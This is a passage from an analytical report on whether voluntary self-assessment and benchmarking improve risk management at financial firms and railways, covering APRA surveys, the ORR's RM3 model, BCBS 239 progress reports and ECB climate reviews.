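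APRA suggests that disclosure scores were weak because firms were waiting for new reporting rules to settle before spending more, and because they had raised their own standards for good disclosure. In 2022, the usual model was the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body. By 2024, another body had incorporated these into new international standards, and Australia was preparing its own reporting law. A firm that had called its reporting mature in 2022 might therefore have given the same reporting a lower score in 2024.

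The second explanation is plausible for only some of the questions. The 2022 questionnaire asked whether a firm published its approach to climate risk, whether it also published metrics and targets, and whether its latest disclosure was aligned with the TCFD. Stricter self-assessment should not change a firm's answer about whether it publishes targets, which is a matter of fact, but judging alignment leaves more room for interpretation. The alignment question had also become dated, because a firm that had moved to the newer standards could lose points by truthfully saying it no longer followed the TCFD. Some firms may also have actually disclosed less, since regulators had begun to look more closely at greenwashing (misleading claims about environmental performance).

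Firms' own judgement could have raised other scores. For eight parts of the risk management framework, the 2022 survey asked firms to choose between answers such as "somewhat embedded" and "mostly embedded". A firm could move from one to the other without changing how it managed risk, so some of the gains may be as unreliable as the losses.

### Did the survey cause the gains?

APRA did not validate the answers in either year. The rise in banks' scores could therefore reflect better practice, better documents, more generous self-assessment, or some combination of these. Firms had some reason to rate themselves generously, because their supervisor would read their answers. The surveys also did not measure losses from climate change, so they provide no evidence about harm.

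Even if practice did improve, firms had other reasons to act. In September 2024, a few months after the survey began, Parliament passed a climate reporting law that required larger companies to start reporting from January 2025. Investors were also asking for more detailed information. APRA had based its guide on the TCFD recommendations, which cover governance, strategy, risk management and metrics as well as disclosure. Firms preparing for the law or responding to investors would therefore have done much of the work that raised their survey scores. They might also have followed the guide without any survey.

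Disclosure scores stalled, although one might have expected them to rise most if the law had been the main cause. This is only weak evidence against the law as the explanation, because a firm has to build the systems that produce climate information before it can report any.

All three sectors had the same guide and the same survey, but only banks improved much. Insurers started from about the same score as banks, so banks did not simply have more room to improve. Any effect the survey had was not enough to raise scores much in the other two sectors. Banks may have faced more pressure from investors, or the survey may have worked only where such pressure already existed.

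A comparison group would have helped to separate these causes. Smaller firms might have served as one because APRA did not invite them to take part in 2022, but that meant APRA had no earlier scores for them. They would also have been an imperfect comparison, because they had fewer resources than large firms and APRA had encouraged them to read the 2022 questionnaire and consider how they would answer it.

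Selection bias, which APRA acknowledged, is another problem. Suppose a sector has 100 firms, of which 50 have strong programmes and would score 60, and 50 have barely started and would score 20. The true average is 40. If 35 of the strong firms and 15 of the weak ones respond, their average score is 48, eight points too high.

The size of the error depends on how many firms are missing and how different they are:

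error = share of firms that did not respond × (average of those that did − average of those that did not)

In the example, the missing firms would have averaged 32, so the error is 0.5 × (48 − 32) = 8 points.

A false trend can appear even if the response rate stays the same. Suppose that two years later no firm has changed, but 45 strong firms and five weak ones respond. The average rises to 56, so the sector appears to have improved by 17 percent, almost as much as Australia's large banks did.

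The real bias was probably smaller for large firms, because about four in five took part in 2022. With the same 16-point gap between firms that responded and firms that did not, the survey average for large firms would have been about three points too high. That error would create a false trend only if it changed between the surveys. APRA's finding that more than three quarters of firms improved is more reliable, because it is based on the same firms over time, but it could still be biased if firms whose climate programmes had gone backwards chose not to answer again.

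Smaller firms responded less often, so their average is likely to be more inflated. The true gap between large and small firms may therefore be wider than the survey shows. This matters more for the customers of small firms than for the stability of the financial system, because among the banks that responded, those scoring above 50 held 96 percent of the assets.

### Asking employees instead of managers

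APRA has also run a survey of risk culture that did not rely on firms' official answers. Risk culture is the habits and attitudes that affect whether staff notice risks, speak up about them and act on them. Boards already have a binding duty to form a view of their firm's risk culture, and the survey helped them do this.

APRA's *Transforming risk culture* describes a pilot at ten general insurers in March and April 2021. APRA sent about 40 questions to every employee, roughly 11,600 people, and an average of 62 percent responded anonymously. The questions covered ten areas, such as accountability and whether people felt able to challenge decisions. A firm's score in each area was the percentage of staff who agreed or strongly agreed with positive statements about it.

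APRA then placed each insurer in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter for each area and sent every firm a detailed report. It also compared departments and found that staff in underwriting and customer service were among the most negative, particularly about controls and responsibilities, so insurers knew where to look first. These reports were closer than the climate survey to the feedback that worked best in health care, because firms received their own results and could see specific weaknesses. APRA suggested that insurers follow up with interviews and focus groups, but let them decide what to fix.

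Ranking firms by quarters always leaves a bottom quarter, so if every firm improves equally, none moves up. The percentages behind the rankings would measure change better. APRA warned even the leading insurers that they had room to improve in all ten areas.

In the pilot, one in five respondents failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention, and APRA excluded their answers. The failure rate was 6 to 7 percent when APRA surveyed 18 banks later in 2021, sending about 165,500 invitations. However, only 42 percent of staff responded at the five largest banks, compared with 59 percent at the others.

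At the banks, three quarters of executives thought their firm had committed enough resources to improving risk management, but legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* concludes that executives were overconfident. If so, self-assessments that senior managers complete or approve, as they probably did for the climate survey, may be too favourable. But risk staff also have a stake in this question, since they would benefit from a larger budget.

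APRA found that, at most of the banks, staff were often least positive about areas its supervisors had already identified as weak. This overlap is only a rough check on the staff survey's results, but the climate survey had no equivalent. The overlap also suggests that supervisors learned less from the staff survey than executives did.

Libatique reports in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* that APRA had surveyed 61 firms and more than 230,000 employees over 18 months. In its report on banks, APRA said it saw value in repeating the survey to track changes, but had not decided when. It does not appear to have published a second round. Without one, the surveys cannot show whether firms fixed the weaknesses identified in their reports.

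### What happened to the binding standards?

APRA (2024) announced with its second climate survey that it planned to consult in 2025 on adding climate risk to CPS 220 and the equivalent for pension trustees, SPS 220. Firms had already answered the survey by then, so the announcement could not have caused the gains. But APRA had been discussing the next steps informally with the industry, and some firms may have guessed that binding rules were coming.

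The change then disappeared from APRA's published plans. In its corporate plan for 2025-26, APRA still listed climate change as a risk it was particularly focused on, but the only climate project it scheduled was a study of how climate change could affect the affordability of general insurance. APRA's *Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026), published in August, lists the changes it intends to make to its standards, and climate risk is not among them. APRA does not seem to have announced that it had dropped or postponed the change.

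Pressure to reduce regulation is a plausible reason for the missing climate standard. In July 2025, ministers asked APRA and other regulators for specific ways to cut firms' compliance costs without weakening safety. A year later, APRA aimed to keep the overall burden of its planned changes on firms roughly neutral, so it would have had to offset any new requirement with savings elsewhere. But neither plan links the missing standard to this aim.

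APRA still went ahead with new binding standards on governance, which cover matters such as the duties of boards. *APRA moves forward with major governance reforms* (Plunket, 2026) describes the draft released in June 2026 as weaker than APRA's 2025 proposals but still a major change. APRA plans for the new requirements to take effect in early 2028. Almost 80 percent of the firms under its heightened supervision had underlying governance problems, which gave it a stronger case for acting than a voluntary survey could.

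Firms that improved their climate practices because they expected binding standards now have less reason to continue. A third survey could test whether their scores last, but neither corporate plan schedules one. The results would also be hard to interpret because the reporting law is still expanding to more companies. A second group became subject to it on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore (2026).

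For some other risks, APRA now combines self-assessment with more pressure on firms. It asked large banks to assess how well they manage their cash needs during the day and to plan how to fix any gaps, and it intends to make sure they do so promptly. In 2026-27, APRA will also require some larger firms to assess their readiness for geopolitical shocks against its minimum expectations. These exercises are more likely than the climate survey to lead to specific fixes, but firms have much less choice about taking part.

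## Has the railway maturity model made British railways safer?

British railways have become much safer over several decades, but there is no good evidence that the Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3) helped. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail safety regulator, has used the model since 2011 to rate how well companies manage health and safety. ORR's inspectors gather evidence themselves, so companies would find it harder to inflate these ratings than their answers to APRA's surveys. But nobody seems to have published an adequate study of whether better-rated companies have fewer accidents. ORR can also prosecute companies or order them to improve, which makes the effect of the ratings hard to isolate.

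### What the model asks of a company

The 26 criteria range from leadership to emergency planning. One of them, corrective action, covers what a company does after an audit, inspection or accident reveals a problem. The table summarises ORR's description of each level.

| Level | What an assessor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Audits and reviews lead to little or no change, and the company has no system for completing actions |
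| 2. Managed | Staff fix immediate causes, or whatever is quick and simple, and senior managers track some of the work |
| 3. Standardised | Staff routinely identify underlying causes, the right people own each action, and the company tracks every action until it is complete |
| 4. Predictable | The board and senior managers provide resources, and the company checks that its actions control the risk |
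| 5. Excellence | The company looks for lessons in other industries, shares its own, and can demonstrate that risk management has improved |

Suppose an audit finds gaps in drivers' training records. A company at level 2 would fill in the missing entries. To reach level 3, it would have to find out why staff had not kept the records, assign someone to fix the cause, and track the work until it was finished at every depot. To reach level 4, it would also have to check later that the fix had worked. On this criterion, a company can therefore reach level 3, the middle of the scale, without showing that its fixes work.

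Assessors consider whether their evidence is consistent, plentiful, sound and recent, and normally choose the level that appears most often. This takes a lot of judgement. In *RM3 2019*, a set of ORR training slides, Galloway (2020) describes an imaginary railway with a thorough procedure for managing change. The procedure names individuals instead of posts, and at least four of those people have left the company. Galloway still rates change management as standardised, but another assessor might reasonably have chosen a lower level.

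### Who uses the ratings?

ORR published the model (RM3) in 2011 as a tool for regulators and extended it to companies in 2017. Its inspectors collect evidence during ordinary inspections and investigations rather than separate RM3 inspections, then use the model to organise their conclusions. Companies cannot opt out of this use of the model.

Companies can also assess themselves. ORR's *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)* page offers spreadsheets that turn a company's answers into charts. Ablitt (2019), an ORR deputy director, says in the talk *RM3* that companies also use the model to compare their own business units and manage contractors. Self-assessment is voluntary ("not mandatory" on Galloway's slide), but the law requires companies to keep improving their safety management, and ORR treats use of the model as a sign that they are committed to this.

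ORR publishes some of its inspectors' ratings in its annual reports. For 2024-25, ORR's *Annex A* gives the usual, lowest and highest levels that inspectors found on each criterion at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's main-line track and signals. For corrective action, the usual level was 3 and the lowest was 2. Network Rail has no British rival of similar size, so the ratings mainly compare it with the published standard, its own past and its regions. They provide little evidence about whether a firm improves when it sees that its peers are ahead.

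Companies have also learned from each other directly. The agenda for ORR's *RM3 Workshop* (2019) included presentations by Transport for London and the contractor Amey. But ORR had not decided how far comparison should go. Ablitt's talk ended with questions, including "To benchmark, or not to benchmark", whether the ratings should influence enforcement, and how ORR could then keep companies using the model openly.

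### Heritage railways and Crossrail

Small railways that run historic trains found some parts of the model hard to apply, so ORR made a version for them with ten criteria and examples from their own work. The criteria do not include corrective action. *Annex A* reports that in 2024-25 inspectors put these railways as a group at level 3 on leadership and incident investigation, level 2 on seven other criteria, and level 1 on managing change. Individual railways' written safety systems ranged from level 1 to level 4, so a struggling railway could see that much better practice was possible in its own sector.

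These ratings cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend. However, Hines writes in *Chief Inspector’s review*, ORR's overview of 2025-26, that heritage railways still rely heavily on individual competence and experience. That resembles level 2 of the model, where good work depends more on particular people than on the organisation.

Crossrail, the company that built London's Elizabeth line, chose RM3 in 2015 to develop the organisation that would run the line's infrastructure. *Using the RM3 process at Crossrail to develop maturity and safety* (Lyons, 2018) describes audits every six months, first of the engineering, maintenance and operations teams and later of senior managers. Charts showed each team where it was weak, and auditors followed up on its corrective actions in the next round. By the fourth round, scores had risen and the gap between the best and worst results had narrowed.

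Crossrail's approach produced specific findings and a plan for improvement, like the feedback that worked best in health care. But safety staff agreed each score with a representative of the team they were assessing, and Lyons acknowledges that the model relies on the scorers' judgement. To make the scores more objective, Crossrail identified the hazards that poor management would create and applied a standard rail method to the safeguards against them. An independent assessment body and Transport for London's internal auditors agreed that the process was adequately controlled, but their agreement did not confirm that each score was right.

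Crossrail's scores would probably have risen somewhat anyway, because a new organisation has to write procedures and train staff before it can operate. Lyons described the results before the Elizabeth line opened, so they could not show whether higher scores led to fewer accidents in service.

### Network Rail's ratings and safety record

ORR tracks harm with an index that counts a death as 1, a major injury to a worker as 0.1 and a minor one as 0.01. Serious train accidents are rare, so ORR also uses a monthly estimate of their risk, based on warning signs such as trains passing red signals.

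Both measures can change for reasons that have little to do with a company's management. ORR's *Annual Report of Health and Safety Performance on Britain’s Railways 2018-19* (2019) reported that harm to passengers and the public had risen after allowing for the number of journeys, and that early signs suggested more passengers had fainted on trains during a hot summer. ORR's *Annual Report of Health and Safety Performance on Britain’s Railways 2019/20* (2020) reported that the estimated risk of train accidents had risen, mainly because heavy rain had destabilised the slopes beside the track.

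The table compares Network Rail's ratings with its safety record in each of four years. The details for 2024-25 come from *Annex A* and ORR's *Track and Train*, and those for 2025-26 come from Hines.

| Year | Inspectors' ratings | Harm and risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 | Many areas fell from "standardised" to "managed" | Train accident risk 20% lower than the target; two workers died |
| 2019-20 | Mostly "managed" or "standardised" | Train accident risk rose across the main line; a train killed two track workers |
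| 2024-25 | "Standardised" overall, with 13 criteria at level 3, eight at level 2 and five not assessed | Train accident risk broadly steady; one passenger died in a collision |
| 2025-26 | Differences between regions and functions persisted | Outcomes broadly stable; a track worker accident was fatal, and level crossing deaths rose |

The ratings show no clear improvement. Many of Network Rail's ratings fell in 2018-19, and by 2024-25 the company was roughly back at its earlier level. However, ORR introduced a more demanding edition of the model in April 2019, so an unchanged rating may still reflect some progress. ORR tells companies never to combine the criteria into a single level, although it described Network Rail as "standardised" overall.

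Inspectors' choice of topics makes the trend harder to interpret, because concentrating on weak areas can make a company look worse than it is. In 2018-19 inspectors looked at fewer areas in more depth, and chose those where they expected to find weaknesses. ORR gave this as one reason why seven ratings fell.

Ratings and outcomes sometimes moved in opposite directions. Network Rail's ratings for managing trees and other lineside hazards improved notably in 2019-20, but recorded cases of trains striking objects rose almost fourfold, mostly because storms blew trees and other things onto the line. The ratings could still be right, because sound preparation might have prevented even more collisions, a benefit that bad weather can easily hide.

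A company's usual level can also hide its most dangerous practices. In 2024-25, inspectors gave Network Rail level 3 for safe systems of work, the arrangements that protect people doing dangerous jobs, but found level 1 in at least one part of the company. A single badly run site can be enough for a serious accident, so the lowest rating may be a better guide to the danger than the most common one.

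### Good paperwork and safe work

ORR repeatedly found gaps between Network Rail's central policies and its local practice. In 2019-20, most of the national evidence on leadership was at level 4, while the evidence from every local route was at level 3. The gap was more serious in local managers' routine checks of their own operations. These checks were often superficial. Staff had little or no training for them, focused on completing a target number of checks, and often recorded missing signatures instead of real dangers.

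Network Rail's own figures were more favourable. A company presentation (Spence, 2019) shows its score for management self-assurance rising from 80 percent in 2014-15 to 90 percent in 2018-19. ORR's findings a year later suggest that this score was a poor guide to the quality of the checks.

By 2024-25, inspectors rated both audit and routine monitoring at level 3, but ORR still wanted more consistent checks across the company. A year later, Hines criticised the whole industry on similar grounds, writing that assurance too often shows that arrangements exist on paper but provides limited evidence that they work in practice. RM3 has not eliminated this decoupling in 15 years. It may still have helped inspectors notice the problem, because they compare what managers have written with what staff do.

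The largest improvement in these reports came after ORR used its legal powers. For years, Network Rail had let people work beside moving trains with only a lookout's flag, horn or whistle to warn them. In 2018-19, inspectors rated central activities such as leadership and audit above safety practices on the ground. Network Rail's existing programme to make track work safer had not met its objectives.

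In July 2019, the month of the two track workers' deaths, ORR issued two improvement notices, which are legal orders to fix a problem by a deadline. The notices gave Network Rail until July 2022 to stop planning work on open lines with only a lookout for protection. Network Rail set up a task force and moved more work to times when lines were closed. Near misses involving track workers have since fallen from 65 a year to 16, and ORR credits the task force.

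This is one case, and the deaths would have put pressure on Network Rail even without the notices. The fall in reported near misses could also partly reflect less reporting, though having fewer people work beside moving trains should reduce the danger. Even so, the improvement came after a specific order with a deadline and funding, which suggests that identifying the weakness was not enough.

### Do higher ratings go with fewer accidents?

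No adequate study of this question appears to have been published. The International Railway Safety Council's listing for Ablitt's talk, *The ORR Risk Management Maturity Model*, says it will assess the relationship between culture, management and performance. But the Council published the presentation, not a research paper, and the text of the slides does not compare ratings with accidents. It mainly explains how ORR and companies use the model.

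Galloway's slides offer a theory of why higher ratings should improve safety. Human performance varies from day to day, so an ordinary lapse is less likely to take a company below the legal minimum if it normally works well above it. This is plausible, but ORR would need accident data to show that the model's levels measure this margin of safety.

The long-term safety record cannot show whether the model made railways safer, because safety began improving well before the model was introduced. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018) charts a decline in fatal train accidents on the main line between 1964 and 2017, with an average of zero over the last ten years. That decade began before ORR published RM3, so the model could hardly have reduced fatal train accidents further. It could still have reduced other harms, such as deaths among track workers, but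 new equipment or better training could also have reduced them.

To test this properly, researchers would rate many railways, or many parts of Network Rail, using the same edition of the model. They would then compare the ratings with later accidents and near misses, adjusted for the amount of traffic or track work. The accidents should come after the ratings because ORR's inspectors use evidence from accident investigations when they rate a company, so an accident can lower a rating. If researchers compared ratings and accidents from the same year, they might wrongly conclude that the rating had predicted the accident.

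### Why this is a weak test of voluntary benchmarking

Railway companies have strong reasons to improve even if nobody rates them. They cannot operate without official approval of their safety arrangements, and ORR inspects them and can prosecute them. ORR prosecuted Network Rail in 2018 after a road vehicle seriously injured a signaller at a level crossing. In April 2025 it issued an improvement notice to a maintenance unit in Manchester after a freight train derailed.

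ORR's chief inspector also attends the Network Rail board's safety committee by invitation and gives an update every six months, according to Network Rail's *Annual Report and Accounts 2026* (2026). A poor rating therefore reaches directors who know that ORR can impose legal orders.

Even Crossrail had a regulatory reason to use the model. It had to satisfy ORR that the new organisation had an adequate safety management system, and it included its RM3 work in the record of hazards and controls that this required. Its rising scores show what a company may do when it needs a regulator's approval, not what it would do for information alone.

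Other institutions also contributed to safety. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes separate roles for the regulator, the accident investigator and the industry. The Branch began work in 2005, six years before RM3, and reports that the railway has since become safer by virtually all significant measures. Its investigations and RM3 have overlapped for most of that time, so the national trend does not show the effect of either one alone.

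Heritage railways might provide a fairer test because there are many of them and they do similar work. ORR could give detailed feedback to a randomly chosen half of them first, though inspectors would still have to tell any railway about immediate dangers or breaches of the law.

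## Do firms score themselves accurately, and do they improve without enforcement?

Banks tend to rate their own risk management more favourably than their supervisors do. They have also been slow to make expensive improvements, even after supervisors told them what was wrong and set a deadline. The best evidence comes from large international banks, because supervisors could check those banks' self-ratings against what they knew from other work. APRA's climate survey, by contrast, relied on unchecked answers.

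The banks were answering authorities with legal power over them, so none of these exercises was entirely voluntary. This could make their answers more or less honest, because expecting to discuss them with a supervisor discourages obvious exaggeration but also gives a bank a reason to look good. Banks that do little while a supervisor is watching would probably do no more if they were free to ignore the exercise.

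### Twenty financial firms rate themselves after the crash

In November 2008, supervisors from seven countries asked 20 of the world's largest financial firms to compare their risk management with the recommendations of five recent studies. According to the Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), each firm rated its practices as fully, partially or not aligned with each of 188 recommendations and observations, grouped into 32 topics. Each firm presented the results to its board and sent them to its main supervisor in early 2009. Supervisors then discussed the ratings with the firms and interviewed 15 of them.

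All 20 firms rated themselves fully aligned on three governance topics, including roles and responsibilities. Only seven did so on the range of scenarios in their stress tests, which estimate losses under bad conditions, and only seven on spotting risks concentrated in one place.

The supervisors judged the ratings "too positive" overall, partly because firms gave themselves full credit for improvements they had only planned or partly completed. APRA's later rule that firms count only formally adopted practices might prevent some of this. But the supervisors also disagreed with firms about existing practice. They were more critical of how well boards and senior managers oversaw risk, how firms decided how much risk to accept, and how well pay and computer systems supported good risk management.

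The supervisors thought the firms' ratings were too high, but they agreed with the firms about which topics were weakest and thought the order from best to worst was broadly right. If they were correct, a regulator could use self-assessments to decide where to look first, but not to judge whether a firm is good enough. The supervisors' confidence in the order is a little hard to reconcile with their criticism of boards, since firms had given themselves the highest marks for governance.

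It is impossible to say how far the firms overrated themselves, because the supervisors did not validate the answers or publish scores of their own. They formed their view from the discussions and what they already knew about each firm. They had just been through a crisis that supervision had failed to prevent, which may have made them harsher than usual.

The exercise also provides some evidence about whether firms improve. In March 2008 the same group had published a range-of-practice report on what helped some firms cope better than others with the first months of the crisis, such as looking at risks across the whole firm. Firms had good reason to read it, yet many had still not fully dealt with the weaknesses it described when the supervisors wrote again in October 2009. The supervisors attributed this to the cost and expertise required, and to the new funding problems that firms had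 faced since the first report. Many of the changes that firms did make were what the supervisors called "low-hanging fruit", such as new reporting lines, which needed little investment.

Nineteen months is a short time to rebuild a global bank's computer systems, so this is not strong evidence that the report failed. But it suggests that a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

Outsiders can check self-assessments more easily when the practice is public. The Enhanced Disclosure Task Force's *2015 progress report on implementation of the EDTF principles and recommendations* (2015) covers what 40 large banks told investors about risk in their 2014 annual reports. In the banks' own assessments, 82 percent said they had fully implemented the recommendations, up from 75 percent a year earlier. But a group of investors and analysts found that fewer than half of the banks gave figures for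 the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract would fail to pay, and that fewer than half gave details of the collateral they held.

These two items may have been unusually weak, and a bank might think a general description satisfies a recommendation even if an investor wants numbers. Still, if 82 percent of the banks had implemented everything, readers should have found both items for most of them.

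### A decade of progress reports on risk data

The longest record comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. During the crisis, many banks could not quickly add up the risks they faced. A bank might have lent to the same company through five of its subsidiaries, each with its own computer system and way of recording the company's name. If the company failed, staff might need days to work out how much the bank stood to lose.

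In January 2013 the Basel Committee published BCBS 239, a set of principles for collecting and reporting data on risk. Eleven of the principles apply to banks and cover areas such as governance, computer systems, accuracy and speed. The Committee expected the most important global banks to comply by January 2016, but some countries never wrote the principles into their own rules.

The Basel Committee has published seven reports on banks' progress. Banks rated themselves for the first three, *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013) and its sequels of January 2015 and December 2015. In the third, the Committee called for an independent evaluation of compliance. Supervisors then rated the banks for the reports of March 2017, June 2018, April 2020 and November 2023. The table gives the main result from six of the seven.

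| Report | Who rated the banks | Number of banks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | The banks | 30 | 10 expected to miss the 2016 deadline |
| January 2015 | The banks | 31 | 14 expected to miss the deadline |
| March 2017 | Supervisors | 30 | 1 had fully complied by the deadline |
| June 2018 | Supervisors | 30 | 3 fully compliant |
| April 2020 | Supervisors | 34 | None fully compliant |
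| November 2023 | Supervisors | 31 | 2 fully compliant |

The figure of three compliant banks comes from the 2020 report's review of the previous round. The total of 30 for March 2017 is the sum of the groups listed in the trade publication Investment Executive's account of that report. The Committee's later reports give slightly different totals for some rounds.

Banks were far too optimistic about meeting the deadline. A year before it, 14 of the 31 banks had said they would miss it, but 30 did. Supervisors made the later assessment and may have applied a stricter standard than the banks had in mind, which may explain some of the difference.

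The optimism continued after supervisors took over the ratings. Investment Executive reported in 2017 that 24 more banks were due to comply by the end of 2018, but none had done so by then. In the next round, supervisors recorded expected dates for all 34 banks, 29 of them before the end of 2021. By June 2022, only two of 31 banks were fully compliant. The Committee described some of the expected dates as covering implementation "fully or in large part", so the forecasts were not quite as wrong as they look. But supervisors had either shared the banks' optimism or passed it on without much correction, which suggests that a bank's plans are harder to check than its current practices.

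### Did the banks get better?

The count of fully compliant banks makes progress look worse than it was, because a bank had to get the top rating on all 11 principles to be counted. If every bank had an 80 percent chance of getting the top rating on each principle, independently of the others, only about 9 percent of banks would get it on all 11. Banks that do well on one principle are likely to do well on others, so the actual share would be higher than 9 percent, but a low count is still compatible with fairly good practice.

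The average ratings are more favourable. Supervisors rated banks on each principle from 1 (not adopted) to 4 (fully compliant). In 2017 most banks made "at best, marginal progress". In the following round, however, the average rose on every principle and no bank received a 1. By 2022 most banks had a 3 or a 4 across the principles, and the averages were generally higher than in 2017.

Progress since 2019 has been mixed. The average ratings for governance, speed of data collection and accuracy of reports fell slightly. One bank received a 1 for governance.

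Some of these falls may reflect closer inspection. The Committee gives this as a possible reason for the changes between 2019 and 2022, along with weaknesses that the pandemic and other shocks had exposed. It had offered a similar explanation in 2020, when the number of fully compliant banks dropped from three to none, saying that banks had analysed their own systems in more depth and widened their projects to cover more kinds of data.

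More thorough validation makes each score more accurate, but it also makes the trend harder to read, because assessors who look harder find more problems. A regulator could have assessors check a few banks by both the old method and the new one in the same year. The difference between the two results would show how much of any fall in scores came from the change in method.

Even after validation, banks in 2022 still tended to rate their own compliance higher than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for several rounds while running multi-year projects to fix widespread data problems. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly and thought their wider data problems fell outside them. This suggests that some overrating may come from vague standards rather than dishonesty.

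Supervisors in some countries test banks with fire drills, in which they describe an imaginary crisis and ask the bank to produce the relevant figures quickly. A drill is harder to pass with paperwork alone, because a bank with an excellent data policy but poor systems will produce the figures late or get them wrong. The pandemic tested banks in a similar way. Regulators asked for detailed figures more often, and some banks had to go back to compiling them by hand.

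### Why progress on risk data was slow

The Committee's explanation has changed. In 2013 banks mainly blamed large, multi-year computer projects, and many were relying on manual workarounds. In 2018 the Committee blamed the complexity and interdependence of these projects. In 2020 it added mergers, which had left some banks with several incompatible systems, and the growing use of outside suppliers.

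By 2023 it was putting more of the blame on management. Many banks had set up programmes and timetables in response to earlier reports, but often with too little money, too narrow a scope and too little attention from the board. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), a January newsletter, still lists resistance to change and insufficient attention from senior managers among the obstacles at certain banks.

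The two explanations are compatible. The work is difficult, and it is also easy to postpone because a bank can trade profitably for years with poor data and suffer only in a crisis. Progress reports showed the banks what to fix but did little to change their incentive to postpone it.

Supervisors mostly responded by sending follow-up letters or telling banks to commission independent reviews. They very rarely used stronger measures, such as requiring a bank to hold more capital or restricting its payments to shareholders, even though several banks had made little progress. In 2023 the Committee urged supervisors to consider these measures for serious, long-standing problems.

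A deadline may achieve little on its own. Suppose new systems would cost a bank €100 million, and the bank sees a 5 percent chance of a €50 million penalty if it does nothing. The expected penalty is only €2.5 million, so the bank will save money by waiting unless the systems are worth at least €97.5 million to it in other ways. Raising the chance of a penalty to 80 percent would raise the expected penalty to €40 million, which might be enough to persuade a bank that already sees some commercial value in better data.

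The record of BCBS 239 fits this account but cannot confirm it. Supervisors used strong measures too rarely for these reports to show whether such measures would have worked. The work may also have needed more than three years, in which case no penalty could have produced sound systems by 2016.

### Climate risk at European banks

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, put more pressure on banks from an earlier stage. In November 2020 it published 13 expectations for managing climate and environmental risks. It then asked 112 banks to assess themselves against these and submit plans for improvement (ECB, *The state of climate and environmental risk management in the banking sector*, 2021).

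Unlike APRA, the ECB assessed the answers and plans before publishing its conclusions. It then examined what banks were telling the public about these risks (ECB, 2022). A more detailed review followed in 2022, covering the banks' policies and procedures and whether banks were applying them (ECB, *Walking the talk*, 2022).

| Stage | Number of banks | Share meeting expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessments and plans, 2021 | 112 | None was close to meeting all of them |
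| Review of public disclosure, March 2022 | 109 | Virtually none disclosed all the basic information |
| Detailed review, November 2022 | 107 | Over 85% had at least basic practices in most areas; under 10% used sufficiently detailed and forward-looking information |

The last row shows clear progress from a low base. A bank with basic practices had made a first map of its exposure to climate risk, assigned responsibility for it, chosen some initial indicators and written a plan to reduce at least part of the risk. These steps matter, but a bank can take them without refusing any loans.

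The ECB found that 55 percent of the banks had designed practices but not implemented them effectively. Some had excluded relevant borrowers from their policies. Others did not use the climate risk information they had when deciding whether to lend, or had not applied their procedures to large parts of their business. This is direct evidence of decoupling, which APRA's survey could only suggest. It probably understates the problem, because the ECB's assessment drew on what banks had submitted, and banks are unlikely to report that they ignore their own policies.

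The reviews also uncovered a different kind of inaccurate self-assessment. In 2021 some banks concluded that climate risk did not affect them, but the ECB found significant shortcomings in how all of them had assessed it. The next year, 21 banks did not report any material exposure, and none of them had fully examined its main types of risk and groups of loans. They seem to have reported little risk because they had not looked for it properly.

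In 2021, half of banks expected climate and environmental risks to have a material effect within three to five years. By 2022, 70 percent did. The ECB thinks the increase is probably due to better assessment. If so, a regulator that treated higher reported risk as a worse result would have penalised banks for assessing their risks better.

### How much did the ECB's deadlines add?

The progress between 2021 and 2022 came before the ECB's main deadlines. The ECB (2022) announced these deadlines with the results of its detailed review, setting a series of dates by which banks had to meet its expectations, ending with full compliance by the end of 2024. The review can therefore show how banks behaved before the deadlines existed, but not what effect the deadlines had.

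The earlier progress can't be credited to voluntary benchmarking, though, because the ECB had already sent banks individual feedback and imposed a first set of binding requirements in 2021. Banks also knew that the findings could affect the ECB's annual assessment of them, which influences how much capital they must hold.

Despite individual feedback from the ECB, the weakest banks, about 10 percent of the group, made no material progress in a year, either because they had not finished their planned work or because they had not acted on the feedback. One in five of all the banks admitted not completing actions their own boards had approved.

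The ECB responded with much more specific feedback, sending each bank a letter that listed about 25 shortcomings on average, with dates for fixing them. It also imposed binding requirements on more than 30 banks to deal with severe weaknesses, and the findings affected the overall supervisory scores of a small number of banks. The ECB has since moved to binding decisions and penalties.

At the same time, the ECB published 26 examples of good practice from 25 institutions, according to PwC's *The ECB puts time pressure on banks regarding climate and environmental risks*. ECB staff had found leading practice in 25 of the 30 areas they examined, though only a quarter of the banks had it in at least one area. These examples made it harder for banks to claim that the expectations were impossible to meet. If one bank can estimate how climate change affects a borrower's chance of default, others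 can probably learn to, though a small bank may lack the staff.

The ECB combined examples, detailed letters, deadlines and binding requirements, so it is hard to credit later improvement to any one of them. Comparing banks that received binding requirements with banks that did not would be misleading, because the ECB imposed the requirements on banks with severe weaknesses. Those banks had more room to improve, and regression to the mean would make some of them look better even if the requirements had no effect.

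The bank-specific dates offer a slightly better test. Two banks with the same shortcoming might have had deadlines six months apart. If banks with earlier deadlines usually fixed the shortcoming first, the deadlines probably made a difference. The ECB would have to compare banks that started from a similar position, because it may have given more time to those with more to do.

### Self-assessments of cyber security

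The same questions about accuracy apply to cyber security programmes that rely on self-assessment, including the UK government's health check of the 350 largest listed firms, the US Nationwide Cybersecurity Review of state and local bodies, and the tool that US bank regulators withdrew in 2025. Tracking the same organisations each year prevents average scores from rising just because weak organisations drop out, but it does not remove the kind of errors that supervisors found at banks.

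An organisation's score could also fall because its answers have become more accurate. A council that has never searched its network for forgotten computers may believe it has none. After its first search, it may give itself a worse mark even though it is now safer. An independent measure, such as the outside counts in the spam trials or an attempt to break in with the organisation's permission, would help tell these cases apart.

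### What can a comparison of these programmes show?

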